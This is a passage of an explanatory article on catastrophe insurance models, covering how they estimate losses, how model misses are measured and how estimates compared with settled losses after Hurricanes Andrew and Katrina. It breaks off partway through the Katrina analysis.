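# Natural catastrophe model errors from Hurricane Andrew to Tohoku, and what they imply for models of attacks and AI risk

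## How catastrophe models work and what counts as a miss

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or floods, and estimates the damage and the insured loss from each. Insurers use these models to set prices, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to check that they could pay their claims after a very bad year. Rating agencies and regulators ask to see the results.

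The first commercial models appeared in the late 1980s. Until then, most insurers projected catastrophe losses from five to 25 years of past claims, a method that the American Academy of Actuaries calls inadequate for pricing and risk management in *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). A severe hurricane may reach a given stretch of coast once in several decades, so a 25-year record may well contain none, and if it contains one, it will exaggerate the danger. Modellers began with US hurricanes and earthquakes (Golnaraghi, Nunn and colleagues, *Managing Physical Climate Risk*, 2018), added terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have since worked on pandemics and cyber attacks.

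Several disasters have cost insurers far more than the models or the people using them had led anyone to expect. The best-known are Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Tohoku earthquake in 2011. This record is useful outside insurance because it is one of the few that let people compare estimates of rare, very large losses with what happened. People who estimate the harm from deliberate attacks or AI systems have far fewer outcomes to check against. "The model was wrong" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

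### One house and one hurricane

Commercial models differ in detail, but they calculate much the same things in the same order: which events can happen, how strong each one is at a given address, how much damage that strength causes, and who pays. One example is a wood-frame house on the Florida coast with $207,500 of building cover, the average in the Academy's worked examples. The policy has a 2% deductible, standard for hurricane wind in the state, so the owner pays the first $4,150 of any loss. The storm and the damage percentages below are invented.

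The model starts from a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a track, size, strength and yearly probability that modellers derive from the historical record and physics. Suppose one of them passes close to the house and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring each year.

The model then calculates the hazard, which for a hurricane is the wind speed at the house. In *Catastrophe Modeling* (2006), Liz Cleary of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter lists the inputs as the storm's central pressure, the distance from its track to the property, and the regional terrain. In this example, the wind speed is 110 miles an hour. At this step, an earthquake model would calculate ground shaking and a flood model would calculate water depth.

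A damage function then converts the wind speed into a share of the building's value. If 110 miles an hour does 10% damage on average to houses of this type, the loss is $20,750. The model's only information about the house comes from the exposure data, which is the insurer's record of location, construction, value and policy terms. In *Why Don't Catastrophe Models Work?* (2006), David Lalonde of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide gives the example of a wood-frame home on the Florida coast. The loss was 26% below the base figure with every feature (roof shape, roof anchorage, shutters, siding and so on) set to its best grade, and 54% above it with every feature set to its worst. Where the insurer has left a field blank, the program fills in a typical value for the area. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, warns in its draft *Catastrophe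 Modeling Primer* (2024) that such assumptions make the result more uncertain.

The last step is to apply the policy terms. Subtracting the $4,150 deductible from $20,750 leaves an insured loss of $16,600. This step can enlarge an earlier error. If the storm actually does 5% damage, the insured loss is $6,225, so a damage estimate twice the true figure produces an insured loss estimate about 2.7 times the true figure.

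The damage ratio is an average, so the spread of damage around it also matters. If every house suffered 2% damage, the deductible would wipe out every claim, but if half suffered none and half suffered 4%, the insurer would pay an average of $2,075 a house. Modellers therefore apply the policy terms to the full range of possible damage, not only the mean. The Academy found that a 2% deductible removes 38% of the average yearly hurricane wind loss across Florida. The share is 20% in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, and 73% in inland Orange County, where most damage is light.

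### From simulated years to a loss curve

Repeating the calculation for every property and every storm gives a loss for each simulated event, and grouping the events by year gives a loss for each simulated year. *What is AAL?* (Sly and Ma, 2013) uses a toy catalogue of ten years, with hurricane losses of 25, 0, 17, 34, 99, 67, 0, 31, 55 and 29 million dollars. Ranking the years from worst to mildest produces the exceedance probability curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses exceed each given amount. One year in ten reached $99 million, so the yearly chance of a loss that large is 10%, and its return period, which is one divided by that probability, is ten years.

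| Yearly chance of at least this loss | Return period | Hurricane, all storms in the year | Hurricane, largest single storm | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $99m | $55m | $250m |
| 20% | 5 years | $67m | $49m | $150m |
| 30% | 3.3 years | $55m | $43m | $0 |
| Average over the ten years | | $36m | $26.5m | $40m |

The bottom row holds the average annual loss, the mean over all simulated years. It equals the sum, over every event in the catalogue, of the event's yearly probability times its loss:

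AAL = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

The hurricane and earthquake columns have similar averages but very different curves, which is why insurers need both outputs. They set the premium by adding expenses and a charge for volatility to the average, and use the curve to work out how much reinsurance and capital they need.

The two hurricane columns are easy to misread because modellers publish separate curves for yearly totals and single events. For the same portfolio, the ten-year loss is $99 million on the yearly-total curve and $55 million on the single-event curve. Anyone who compares the combined cost of a busy season with a single-event curve will wrongly conclude that the model missed.

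Catalogues used in practice run to 10,000 years or more. In a 10,000-year catalogue, the 100-year loss is the loss in the hundredth-worst year. The *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from Verisk, the data company that owns AIR, puts the worldwide average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion, the 20-year loss at $309 billion and the 100-year loss at $477 billion. Verisk's 100-year figure in 2021 was $285 billion. A year with $290 billion of insured losses would therefore be rarer than once in a century on the 2021 curve but more frequent than once in twenty years on the 2026 curve. Verisk attributes the rise to more insured property in dangerous places, newly covered regions and revised models. A fair comparison of a disaster with a model has to use the curve published before the disaster.

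### Three separate tests

People who argue about whether a model failed are often running different tests. It helps to give the tests names.

The curve test checks whether the exceedance probability curve published before a loss included a loss that large, and at what return period. Every part of the model affects the result, but the test mainly evaluates event generation, because no other test directly checks the yearly probability of a single extreme loss.

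One large loss does not refute a curve. A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so the chance of at least one within ten years is 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10), and within thirty years it is 26%. The NAIC notes that people often read "100-year" as a schedule, when such an event could occur in consecutive years or not occur for centuries. Across ten independent regions, each with a correct curve, the chance that at least one suffers a 100-year loss within ten years is 63%.

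If a loss with a published return period of 100 years occurs within a decade, that is still evidence against the published estimate. Suppose a critic thinks the true return period is 25 years. The chance of at least one such loss in a decade is 34% on the critic's view and 9.6% on the published view, so an observer who sees one should multiply the odds they give the critic's view over the published one by about three and a half. Two or more in the same decade would be much harder to attribute to luck, since the probability of that is 0.4% if the published estimate is correct.

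If a loss occurs that a model gave zero probability, the model was wrong, because bad luck can't explain it. The clearest case is Tohoku. Tabucchi and Grossi, who worked for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the main modelling firms, report in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* that the largest earthquake considered credible on that section of the Japan Trench had been magnitude 8.3. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 was magnitude 9.0.

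A 10,000-year catalogue is a sample, and a longer one would contain larger losses. When an event exceeds every loss in the catalogue, one therefore has to find out whether the modeller ruled it out or the sample simply did not include it. A national loss curve can also hide an excluded event. Lalonde plotted Katrina on the curve from AIR's pre-2005 model and found losses of that size and greater, which is a reasonable defence of the curve as an estimate of total losses. But simulated storms over Miami can produce losses that large whether or not the catalogue contains anything like the flooding of New Orleans. The test for a miss is more informative when it covers the region and type of event as well as the total loss.

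The estimate test compares modellers' post-event estimates of insured loss with the actual loss. Once modellers know a hurricane's track and wind speeds, or an earthquake's magnitude and measured shaking, they can run the real event through the program and publish an estimate. The comparison tests the conversion of wind or shaking into damage, the database of insured property, the policy terms, and any allowance the modeller adds for costs outside the program, but not the event probabilities. Errors in these estimates are common. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Cleary reported, modelled and paid losses diverged most for commercial property, and figures for single companies diverged more than figures for the whole industry.

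A modeller can fail one of these tests and pass the other. RMS had ruled out the Tohoku earthquake in advance, but one month after it struck the firm estimated the insured loss at $21 billion to $34 billion, and a year later Tabucchi and Grossi wrote that the total was "tracking well". Both worked for RMS, and the firm's estimates for separate types of insurance were too high in some cases and too low in others.

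The average test compares the modelled average annual loss with the mean of actual losses over a run of years. It checks whether the whole chain, from frequency to policy terms, is about right for ordinary events. The two averages must cover the same range of events, as *FAQs about Average Annual Loss* (Sly and Ma, 2013) shows with Australian bushfires. Insurers lost an average of 123 million Australian dollars a year from 1967 to 2011, while AIR's model gave about 200 million, because the modelled average includes very rare fires that 45 years of history are unlikely to contain. The largest fire on record matched a 50-year loss on the modelled curve. When Sly and Ma discarded all modelled losses beyond that point, the modelled average fell to 127 million, very close to actual losses.

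The correction is legitimate, but it leaves more than a third of the modelled average unchecked, because that share came from losses beyond the 50-year point. The cut-off also comes from the model being tested. For some perils, most of the average loss comes from events too rare to check this way. Sly and Ma estimated that losses rarer than once in 500 years make up more than 80% of the average annual loss from earthquakes in the New Madrid zone of the central United States, compared with about 15% in California. No existing claims record can confirm or refute the New Madrid figure.

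Verisk estimates that global insured losses, adjusted for inflation and growth in property, averaged just under $140 billion a year over both the past five and the past ten years. That is about a fifth below the $171 billion a year its model predicts. The model may be too high, or the decade may not have included one of the very largest disasters.

Regulators use more than one comparison to judge a model. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2017) decides whether insurers may use a hurricane model to set home insurance rates in the state. Its forms cover loss exceedance estimates, validation comparisons, and comparisons of historical and modelled average losses.

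### Settled losses and the settled-to-modelled ratio

The natural way to measure a miss is to divide the settled loss (the insured loss once insurers have paid most claims) by the modelled loss. A settled-to-modelled ratio above 1 means the modelled loss was too low. The ratio suits the estimate and average tests, but the curve test gives a return period instead.

For US disasters, the settled loss usually comes from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of Verisk that has collected insurers' losses since 1949. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* explains the method. PCS opens a file when it expects an event to cause more than $25 million of insured damage and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. It then surveys insurers, aiming to cover companies with at least 70% of premiums in each affected state, and scales their losses up to the whole market. If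 insurers with 80% of the home market report $1 billion, the estimate for home insurance is $1.25 billion. Commercial losses are too few and too large for simple scaling, so the staff also rely on judgement and on what accountants and lawyers find. PCS publishes its first figure after about two weeks. For large events it repeats the survey, and it generally closes the file when two surveys in a row give the same total. This took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Katrina.

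Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation also collects claims by named hurricane on its *Catastrophe Reporting Form* (2026), and national insurance associations and large reinsurers publish their own totals. The quality of these sources varies. For Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, even PCS relies on a panel of companies that give their views of the industry loss. PCS staff then choose a figure by "expert judgment", so a settled loss of that kind is also partly an estimate.

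Each ratio must compare losses that cover the same categories before the ratios can be averaged across events, because mismatches in coverage can be larger than the error under study. PCS totals leave out flood claims on the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program, offshore energy, ocean shipping and public property. Since Hurricane Harvey in 2017, PCS has also published the federal flood figures, according to Verisk's *PCS and NFIP to Report Aggregate Flood Loss Estimates* (2017). According to Lalonde, AIR's modelled losses in 2006 left out claims-handling costs, inland flooding, offshore property, clean-up of hazardous waste and indirect business interruption, which only partly overlap with the PCS exclusions.

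Three sources of loss that cause trouble for models recur in accounts of these disasters. Demand surge is the rise in repair costs when a large disaster makes labour and materials scarce. Users can switch it on or off, so two people running the same model on the same storm can report different modelled losses. Storm surge is sea water that a storm drives ashore above the normal tide. Contingent business interruption is insured loss of income at an undamaged business whose supplier or customer the disaster hit.

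The size of a model's miss on Katrina depends heavily on which settled loss it is compared with. Lalonde's modelled figure was $34.0 billion, which included a 30% allowance for demand surge and assumed that private insurers would pay for a tenth of the flood and surge damage. He presented it in May 2006, when far more was known than in the first week, beside a PCS total of $38.1 billion. The first PCS figure was lower, according to ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005). Insurance Journal (2006) gave $40.6 billion a year after the storm, and its *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010) gave $41.1 billion from private insurers plus $16.1 billion from the federal flood programme. *Hurricane Katrina*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, put the total insured loss at $105 billion in 2024 prices.

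| Katrina loss used as the settled figure | Amount | Ratio to the $34.0bn modelled |
|---|---|---|
| PCS, October 2005 | $34.4bn | 1.01 |
| PCS, as shown in May 2006 | $38.1bn | 1.12 |
| Private insurers, one year on | $40.6bn | 1.19 |
| Private insurers, five years on | $41.1bn | 1.21 |
| Private insurers plus federal flood programme | $57.2bn | 1.68 |
| Swiss Re total, in 2024 prices | $105bn | 3.09 |

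The most useful of these ratios is 1.21. Those above it in the table use incomplete counts. Adding the federal programme includes losses that Lalonde's estimate mostly left out on purpose, and the last row compares dollars from different years.

Government cover distorts the Tohoku numbers in the same way. RMS's estimate for home insurance, 330 billion to 460 billion yen, excluded the share that the Japanese state pays. Total home claims reached 1,224 billion yen, of which the state owed 555 billion. The total was 3.1 times the middle of the RMS range, while the private share, which is the comparable figure, was 1.7 times. The model was too low on either measure, but nearly half of the apparent factor of three comes from counting claims that the estimate excluded.

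Claims-handling costs (fees for adjusters, investigators and lawyers) cause a smaller and steadier distortion. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures property on the Texas coast, leaves them out of its modelled losses, and its staff recommend adding 15% to cover them, according to TWIA's *Hurricane Model Output 2025* (2025). At that rate, dividing a settled loss that includes these costs by a modelled loss that omits them would give 1.15 even if the model were perfect. PCS and the Florida form both list these costs separately, so the adjustment is usually possible.

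Even a well-matched ratio can make a model look better than it is. Harry White of PCS told the trade news site Artemis that modellers increasingly use PCS data to validate and calibrate their programs (*How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*). Once a modeller has adjusted the damage functions to reproduce the claims from a storm, a ratio near 1 for that storm reflects the adjustment. Testing the model requires ratios from events that happened after the version that produced the estimate was built.

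## Hurricane Andrew, 1992: whose estimate was wrong

Insurers' own estimates of Hurricane Andrew's losses were much further from the settled total than the one model estimate on record. The storm came ashore near Homestead, south of Miami, on 24 August 1992 and reached Louisiana two days later. AIR Worldwide (2017) cites a PCS total of $15.5 billion in insured losses, of which $15.0 billion fell in Florida. No earlier hurricane had cost insurers much more than $4 billion. Histories of catastrophe modelling often start with Andrew, but most insurers in 1992 worked from premiums and past claims and did not use a catastrophe model.

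### The $7 billion ceiling

Before Andrew, the industry thought the worst possible hurricane would cost all insurers together about $7 billion, according to Karen Clark, who founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR, later AIR Worldwide) in 1987 (PropertyCasualty360, 2016). *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (Stipp, Fortune, 1997) similarly reported that industry experts in the mid-1980s had put the worst case below $10 billion.

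The $7 billion figure may have started as a hypothetical. *Research Publications*, the catalogue of the Insurance Research Council, an industry research body, lists a 1980s study of which insurers and reinsurers would pay if two hurricanes cost $7 billion each. If this is the source, people later mistook an assumption for a maximum. Larger estimates were already in print. The abstract of Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment in Management* (1986), which proposed estimating losses by computer simulation, cites researchers who thought that insured catastrophe losses could exceed $16 billion in a year.

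A company could estimate its own loss by multiplying the industry's loss by its market share. Reinsurers had little else to go on, since they asked clients only for premiums by state and line of business, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). British insurers reasoned partly this way on the day of landfall, in comments for The Independent's *Hurricane may cost firms dollars 15bn*. Royal Insurance had 0.67% of the Florida market and 1,800 policies in the south of the state, and its spokesman expected to pay about $10 million. If Royal's share of the damage matched its share of the market, that implied a Florida loss of $1.5 billion for all insurers. The same share of the settled $15.0 billion would have been about $100 million. Royal may have had few policies in the storm's path, but no one could tell that from its statewide market share. An insurer with 1% of Florida's premiums, all of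 them in Homestead, would have got the same estimate as one with 1% spread across the inland north.

Past claims were no better a guide, because the recent past had been quiet. Andrew was the first major hurricane to strike Florida in 17 years, and Stipp dates the lull in Atlantic hurricanes from about 1970. Long lulls are not unusual even on a dangerous coast. A 25-year loss, which has a 4% chance of occurring in any given year, has a 44% chance of not occurring in 20 years (0.96^20).

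There was also far more property to destroy. Florida's population doubled between 1970 and 1990, Clark writes in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, and premiums grew more slowly than the value of the property they covered. Stipp reports that insured values on the Florida coast rose 54% between 1988 and 1993 alone, or about 9% a year. If insured values double while premiums rise by half, a loss estimate tied to premiums ends up 25% too low, even if its assumptions about the weather are right. Adjusting old claims for inflation does not solve the problem either, because it corrects the price of each house but not the number of houses. In an academic account of Andrew, Keykhah puts the losses from Hurricane Betsy, which hit the region in 1965, at about $3 billion in 1992 dollars, less than a fifth of Andrew's.

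Insurers had once kept better records. Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, describe how companies used to mark each insured property on a map with a pin, so that one fire or storm could not ruin them. The work was slow and no great losses came, and most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s some companies used computers to estimate what a few chosen storms would cost them, but not how likely those storms were or what other storms would cost. Most reinsurers had only state totals. A broker quoted in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) recalled that county-level figures would have seemed "crazy granular".

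Hurricane Hugo should have warned insurers, but it reassured them. It was a Category 4 storm, one step below the top of the scale, and people remembered it as having hit Charleston, South Carolina. Insurers concluded that a powerful hurricane striking a city cost $4 billion. But Clark points out that Hugo's strongest winds came ashore well to the north, in thinly populated country near McClellanville. The Miami area had nearly four times as many people as Charleston. One person at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, reasoned that Andrew must cost less than Hugo because Hugo had hit Charleston and Andrew had missed Miami.

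### AIR's estimate and the others

Within hours of landfall, AIR ran the storm through its hurricane model and faxed a loss estimate of about $13 billion to its 30 or so clients, most of them London reinsurers. Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds the loss would not exceed $6 billion. Reactions ran from "skepticism to outrage", AIR's Bill Churney told Business Insurance (2012). Clark had doubts too, and has written that she needed a few hours to muster the courage to release the number.

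Accounts differ on how AIR phrased its estimate, and whether the estimate was wrong depends on the phrasing. Churney and Ma write that losses "could reach as high as" $13 billion, an upper bound that proved too low. Clark wrote in 2016 that the loss "could exceed" $13 billion, which is a correct lower bound, but she also used "as high as" in an interview with Insurance & Technology. The oldest wording found is in Business Insurance's *Computer models offer insurers more data on risk* (1997), published five years after the storm, which reported her account that AIR had estimated that losses "would total" $13 billion. Only this version is a central estimate, so only it gives a meaningful ratio of settled to modelled losses.

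The PCS total is 1.19 times AIR's estimate. AIR made the estimate two days before Andrew reached Louisiana, and if it covered Florida alone, the ratio is 1.15. Some of the shortfall may come from the wind data rather than the model, because meteorologists first classed Andrew as Category 4 and the National Hurricane Center later raised it to Category 5. A baseline of model errors should list Andrew at about 1.2.

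This is a good result for an estimate made on the first day. Others that newspapers reported over the following weeks were much worse. On 5 September, the Los Angeles Times' *Insurer Uses Hurricane to Promote Rate Hike* (1992) put insured damage in Florida at $7.3 billion, without naming the estimator. Five days later, *Andrew may cost Lloyd's pounds 500m* (Moore, 1992) quoted the head of a Lloyd's underwriters' association, who put insured losses worldwide at $7 billion to $8 billion. The same article reported that State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, expected claims of $1.5 billion. State Farm's home insurance company eventually lost $4 billion.

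| Estimate | Date in 1992 | Amount | Settled loss divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's assumed worst hurricane | Before the storm | $7bn | 2.2 |
| AIR's model | 24 August | $13bn | 1.2 |
| Nicholas Balcombe, loss assessor | 24 August | $15bn | 1.0 |
| Florida only, Los Angeles Times | 5 September | $7.3bn | 2.1 |
| Lloyd's underwriters' association | 10 September | $7bn–$8bn | 1.9–2.2 |
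| State Farm's own claims | 10 September | $1.5bn | 2.7 |

The September estimates came from people who were already receiving claims, yet they were still about half the settled loss or less. According to Moore, there were fears of a $20 billion bill at landfall, and underwriters then tried to work out how much of the damaged property was insured. This correction was sensible but too large. Damage to individual buildings was also worse than insurers were used to. The Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992) reported on 24 September that Prudential had quadrupled its own forecast to more than $1 billion. Prudential said that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of a property's insured value, while Andrew was averaging 50%. Even compared with 30%, that would raise losses by a factor of only 1.7. To explain a fourfold increase, Prudential must have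 first assumed far milder damage than its past maximum or badly undercounted the damaged properties.

The closest estimate came from Nicholas Balcombe, who ran a British firm of loss assessors and had no model. On the day of landfall he told The Independent that his "best educated guess" was $15 billion. He also thought the storm might next hit land near Galveston, Texas, which it did not. Many people were guessing that day, and one of them was likely to be close. AIR's number deserves more weight because a repeatable calculation produced it, but it is still one estimate of one storm. Errors in the wind speed, property values and damage functions may have partly cancelled out.

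Another reason for caution is that most of this story comes from modellers. Accounts of the fax and the $13 billion go back to Clark or to AIR, and both have used the story to sell models. Gary Kerney of PCS also told Claims Journal that people put little faith in the modellers' numbers at first, but PCS and AIR now have the same owner. Newspapers from 1992 independently confirm the industry's low estimates, and Stipp's reporting supports the low worst case, but neither confirms AIR's figure. Modellers would also have had less reason to retell the story if AIR had estimated $5 billion or $40 billion, so a baseline should count the episode as a remembered success, which is as open to selection as a remembered failure.

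Churney and Ma cite AIR's documentation from 1992, which described simulated Florida hurricanes with insured losses above $40 billion. Andrew was therefore well inside the range that AIR considered possible. They give no return period for a $15.5 billion loss, so the record does not show whether AIR had the frequency right.

### Insolvencies, new reinsurers and public review

The insurance industry as a whole could afford Andrew, since it had about $160 billion of capital, ten times the loss. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992), an analyst at the rating agency A.M. Best predicted only a few failures, among companies with too many policyholders in the affected area and too little reinsurance.

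AIR counts eleven insurers that became insolvent, and Stipp counts twelve. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites an Insurance Information Institute count of at least 16 failures in 1992 and 1993, a period long enough to include failures with other causes. The insolvent companies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to state guaranty fund figures in PropertyCasualty360 (2007). These counts leave out companies rescued by their owners. State Farm's home insurance company was insolvent until its parent put in emergency capital, and Prudential planned to put $900 million into its own subsidiary.

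Reinsurers also lost money because they had relied on a low estimate of the worst case, which nobody had derived from the property on the coast. Most of them, Stipp reports, had sold cover without an upper limit because a worst case under $10 billion seemed affordable and decades away. They had charged too little for the same reason.

Models spread quickly after that. Eight new reinsurers opened in Bermuda with about $4 billion of capital, and they used models to choose which risks to take. Insurers resumed recording what they covered, first by county, a few years later by postal code, and eventually by the coordinates of each building, as Clark told Business Insurance (2017). In 1997 the Bermuda companies admitted to Stipp that nobody had tested the models against many years of losses. They argued that even if a model's estimates were consistently too low, they could still use it to identify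 the riskier of two contracts. That is true, but a reinsurer also has to decide how much capital to hold, which depends on the size of the estimated losses.

Clark later thought that the models had made insurers complacent again. In her 2016 article she warned that insurers were treating the modelled 100-year loss as if it were the cost of a 100-year storm. The models put the 100-year loss for Texas at about $40 billion. A hurricane of 100-year strength would cost much less on most of the Texas coast, but more than $150 billion if it struck at the worst points near Houston and Galveston. By then Clark was selling a method based on such storms, so she had a commercial interest in the argument, but her arithmetic is sound.

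The models became a political issue in Florida because insurers used them to justify large increases in home insurance prices. Bill Nelson, the state's insurance commissioner, vowed not to let consumers "become hostage to a computer". The legislature had already created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to judge whether the models were fit for setting rates. Under the Florida Legislature's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), the commission has 12 unpaid members. Five are academics in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design, meteorology and structural engineering, and the others include the state's consumer advocate and actuaries from industry and government.

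Insurers filing home insurance rates must use methods that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust the results. The Commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year. Modellers have to show it their trade secrets, which it discusses in closed but recorded sessions, so outsiders learn its decisions but can't see all the evidence behind them. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* subjects Florida's publicly owned hurricane model to the same review. The Commission's latest *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) went to the governor in November 2025, when the statistics expert's seat was vacant.

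### A freak storm or a quiet record

Three months after the storm, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, an article in an actuaries' newsletter, that Andrew was about as intense as Hugo, which had struck South Carolina only three years before. Insurers therefore could not defend their rules by saying that Andrew was a freak and they had been unlucky. The difference was where it struck. Dade County alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. Clark added that a hurricane of similar strength had hit New England in 1938, and that a severe one there in 1992 could well cost insurers more than $20 billion. Insurers should expect to pay for multi-billion-dollar hurricanes every few years.

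Andrew's later upgrade to Category 5 weakens the comparison with Hugo. Only four hurricanes are known to have struck the continental United States at that strength since 1900, so in wind speed Andrew was rarer than Clark believed. The rest of her argument does not depend on the category. Insurers were lucky with the storm's track. Clark later estimated that the same storm would have cost them about $60 billion if it had hit Miami. Andrew could plausibly have cost four times as much as it did, so it is a poor example of a worst case.

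Her forecast also held up, with Hurricane Opal in 1995 and Katrina in 2005. Opal cost insurers $2.1 billion, which made it their third most expensive hurricane at the time, after Andrew and Hugo, according to a 1998 book from the National Academies.

The insurers' rules and AIR's model both drew on the past, but the insurers relied on claims records, which combine how often storms came with how much property was in their way at the time. Someone who has only the total cannot adjust it when one of these changes. A catastrophe model treats them separately. It takes storm frequencies from a century of hurricanes along the whole coast, including those that hit empty beaches and caused no insured losses, and applies them to the buildings that stand there now. Andrew is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating from a short, quiet claims record, but only weak evidence against simulation.

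A century of hurricane records is also short. Stipp described the work of Kam-biu Liu of Louisiana State University, who drilled into the beds of coastal lakes and dated the layers of beach sand that intense hurricanes had washed into them. Near Western Lake, in the Florida panhandle, about five times as many intense hurricanes seem to have come ashore between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago as in the last thousand years. Liu thought it too early to speak of a cycle. But a simulated catalogue based on twentieth-century hurricanes would not reflect such a change, just as the claims files of 1992 did not reflect the risk of a storm like Andrew.

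## Hurricane Katrina, 2005: storm surge, broken levees and understated property values

Hurricane Andrew led insurers to use catastrophe models, and Katrina was the first very large disaster to test them. *The catastrophe modeling response to Hurricane Katrina* (Muir-Wood and Grossi, 2008) calls Katrina by far the greatest US catastrophe since the models became widely used in the mid-1990s. The storm crossed southern Florida on 25 August 2005, strengthened over the Gulf of Mexico, and came ashore again at Buras, Louisiana, on 29 August. It flooded up to 80% of New Orleans and killed nearly 2,000 people.

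That day the three main modelling firms published loss estimates whose midpoints were between 30% and 46% of what private insurers eventually paid. Several factors made the estimates too low, and enough figures survive to estimate roughly how much some of them contributed.

### Two years of estimates

PCS's final estimate, issued in August 2007, was more than $41 billion, according to Lorsolo and Ramanathan (2015) of AIR. The last column below shows $41.1 billion, the private insurers' total quoted earlier, divided by the midpoint of each estimate.

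| Date | Source | Estimate | Settled loss divided by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2005 | EQECAT | $15bn to more than $30bn | 1.8 |
| 29 August | EQECAT | $9bn–$16bn | 3.3 |
| 29 August | RMS | $10bn–$25bn | 2.3 |
| 29 August | AIR | $12bn–$26bn | 2.2 |
| 30 August | AIR | $18bn–$25bn | 1.9 |
| 2 September | RMS | $20bn–$35bn | 1.5 |
| 9 September | RMS | $40bn–$60bn | 0.8 |
| 28 September | AIR | $26.1bn | 1.6 |
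| 4 October | PCS, first survey | $34.4bn | 1.2 |
| February 2006 | PCS | $38.1bn | 1.1 |

The landfall figures come from Business Insurance's *Katrina damages could tally up to $25 billion* (2005). Later accounts often shorten them to "$15 billion to $25 billion", which hides how much the firms' estimates differed. EQECAT's estimate, the lowest of the three that day, had been much higher on the Sunday before. Insurance Journal's *Katrina Could Cost Insurers Up to $30 Billion, Forecasters Say* (2005) shows that EQECAT's first range assumed a landfall south of New Orleans. The eye then passed east of the city, and EQECAT almost halved its estimate just as the levees were breaking.

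None of the ranges published on 29 or 30 August contained the settled loss. AIR Worldwide (2005) said its first range reflected uncertainty about the storm's characteristics at landfall. A day later, with better data on the track and winds, AIR cut the width of the range from $14 billion to $7 billion. The settled loss was $16 billion above the top of the narrower range. The better data did not make the estimate much more accurate, because most of the error came from things the range did not cover.

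Some people in the industry saw this within days. Paul Kneuer of the reinsurance broker Holborn described the 2 September estimates as wind-only and "all on the low side" (Kneuer (2005), in *Using Cat Simulation Models After the Loss*). He said they probably left out claims-handling costs, insured flood damage, most marine losses, fallen trees far inland, mould, fires, looting, and the cost of long evacuations.

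Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses* (2005) reports that RMS added the flooding of New Orleans to its estimate on 9 September, valuing it at $15 billion to $25 billion of a new total of $40 billion to $60 billion. The midpoint of that total looks too high against the PCS total, but the two may not cover the same losses. Kneuer noted that RMS counted offshore rigs, which PCS leaves out. RMS also did not divide the flood figure between private insurers and the federal flood programme, which eventually paid $16.3 billion. If the RMS total included federal payments, its midpoint was slightly too low. Either way, the midpoint was much closer than any estimate from the first week.

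### AIR's figures by state

The table Lalonde presented in May 2006 is the fullest comparison of modelled and settled losses. The first two columns of figures below are his, in billions of dollars, and the third gives the PCS state figures from August 2007.

| State | AIR | PCS, early 2006 | PCS, August 2007 | Early 2006 PCS divided by AIR | Final PCS divided by AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 20.8 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
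| Mississippi | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Alabama | 1.6 | 1.1 | | 0.69 | |
| Florida | 0.7 | 0.5 | | 0.71 | |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | | 1.0 | |
| Total | 34.0 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 1.12 | 1.21 |

AIR's estimate was too low in Louisiana and Mississippi, where the damage was worst, and too high in Alabama and Florida. In early 2006 the shortfall was $4.8 billion, and the overestimates reduced the net error to $4.1 billion. A national ratio therefore makes a model look a little better than it is when errors in different places partly cancel out.

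Claims Journal (2005) gives the first PCS loss figures as $22.6 billion for Louisiana and $9.8 billion for Mississippi. By August 2007 Louisiana's total had grown by 12% and Mississippi's by 41%. On the final figures, the ratio between AIR's estimates and the PCS losses was worse in Mississippi, where the damage came from wind and from surge along the open coast, than in Louisiana, where the levees broke. The same comparison in early 2006 would have shown Louisiana as AIR's bigger problem.

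### Splitting the miss into factors

Estimating how the model would have done without AIR's two allowances, 30% for demand surge and a 10% share of water damage, requires removing them one at a time.

Dividing $34.0 billion by 1.3 to remove demand surge gives $26.2 billion. AIR's last estimate of September 2005, which covered wind, storm surge and flood, was $26.1 billion, so it is very probably the $34.0 billion estimate before demand surge.

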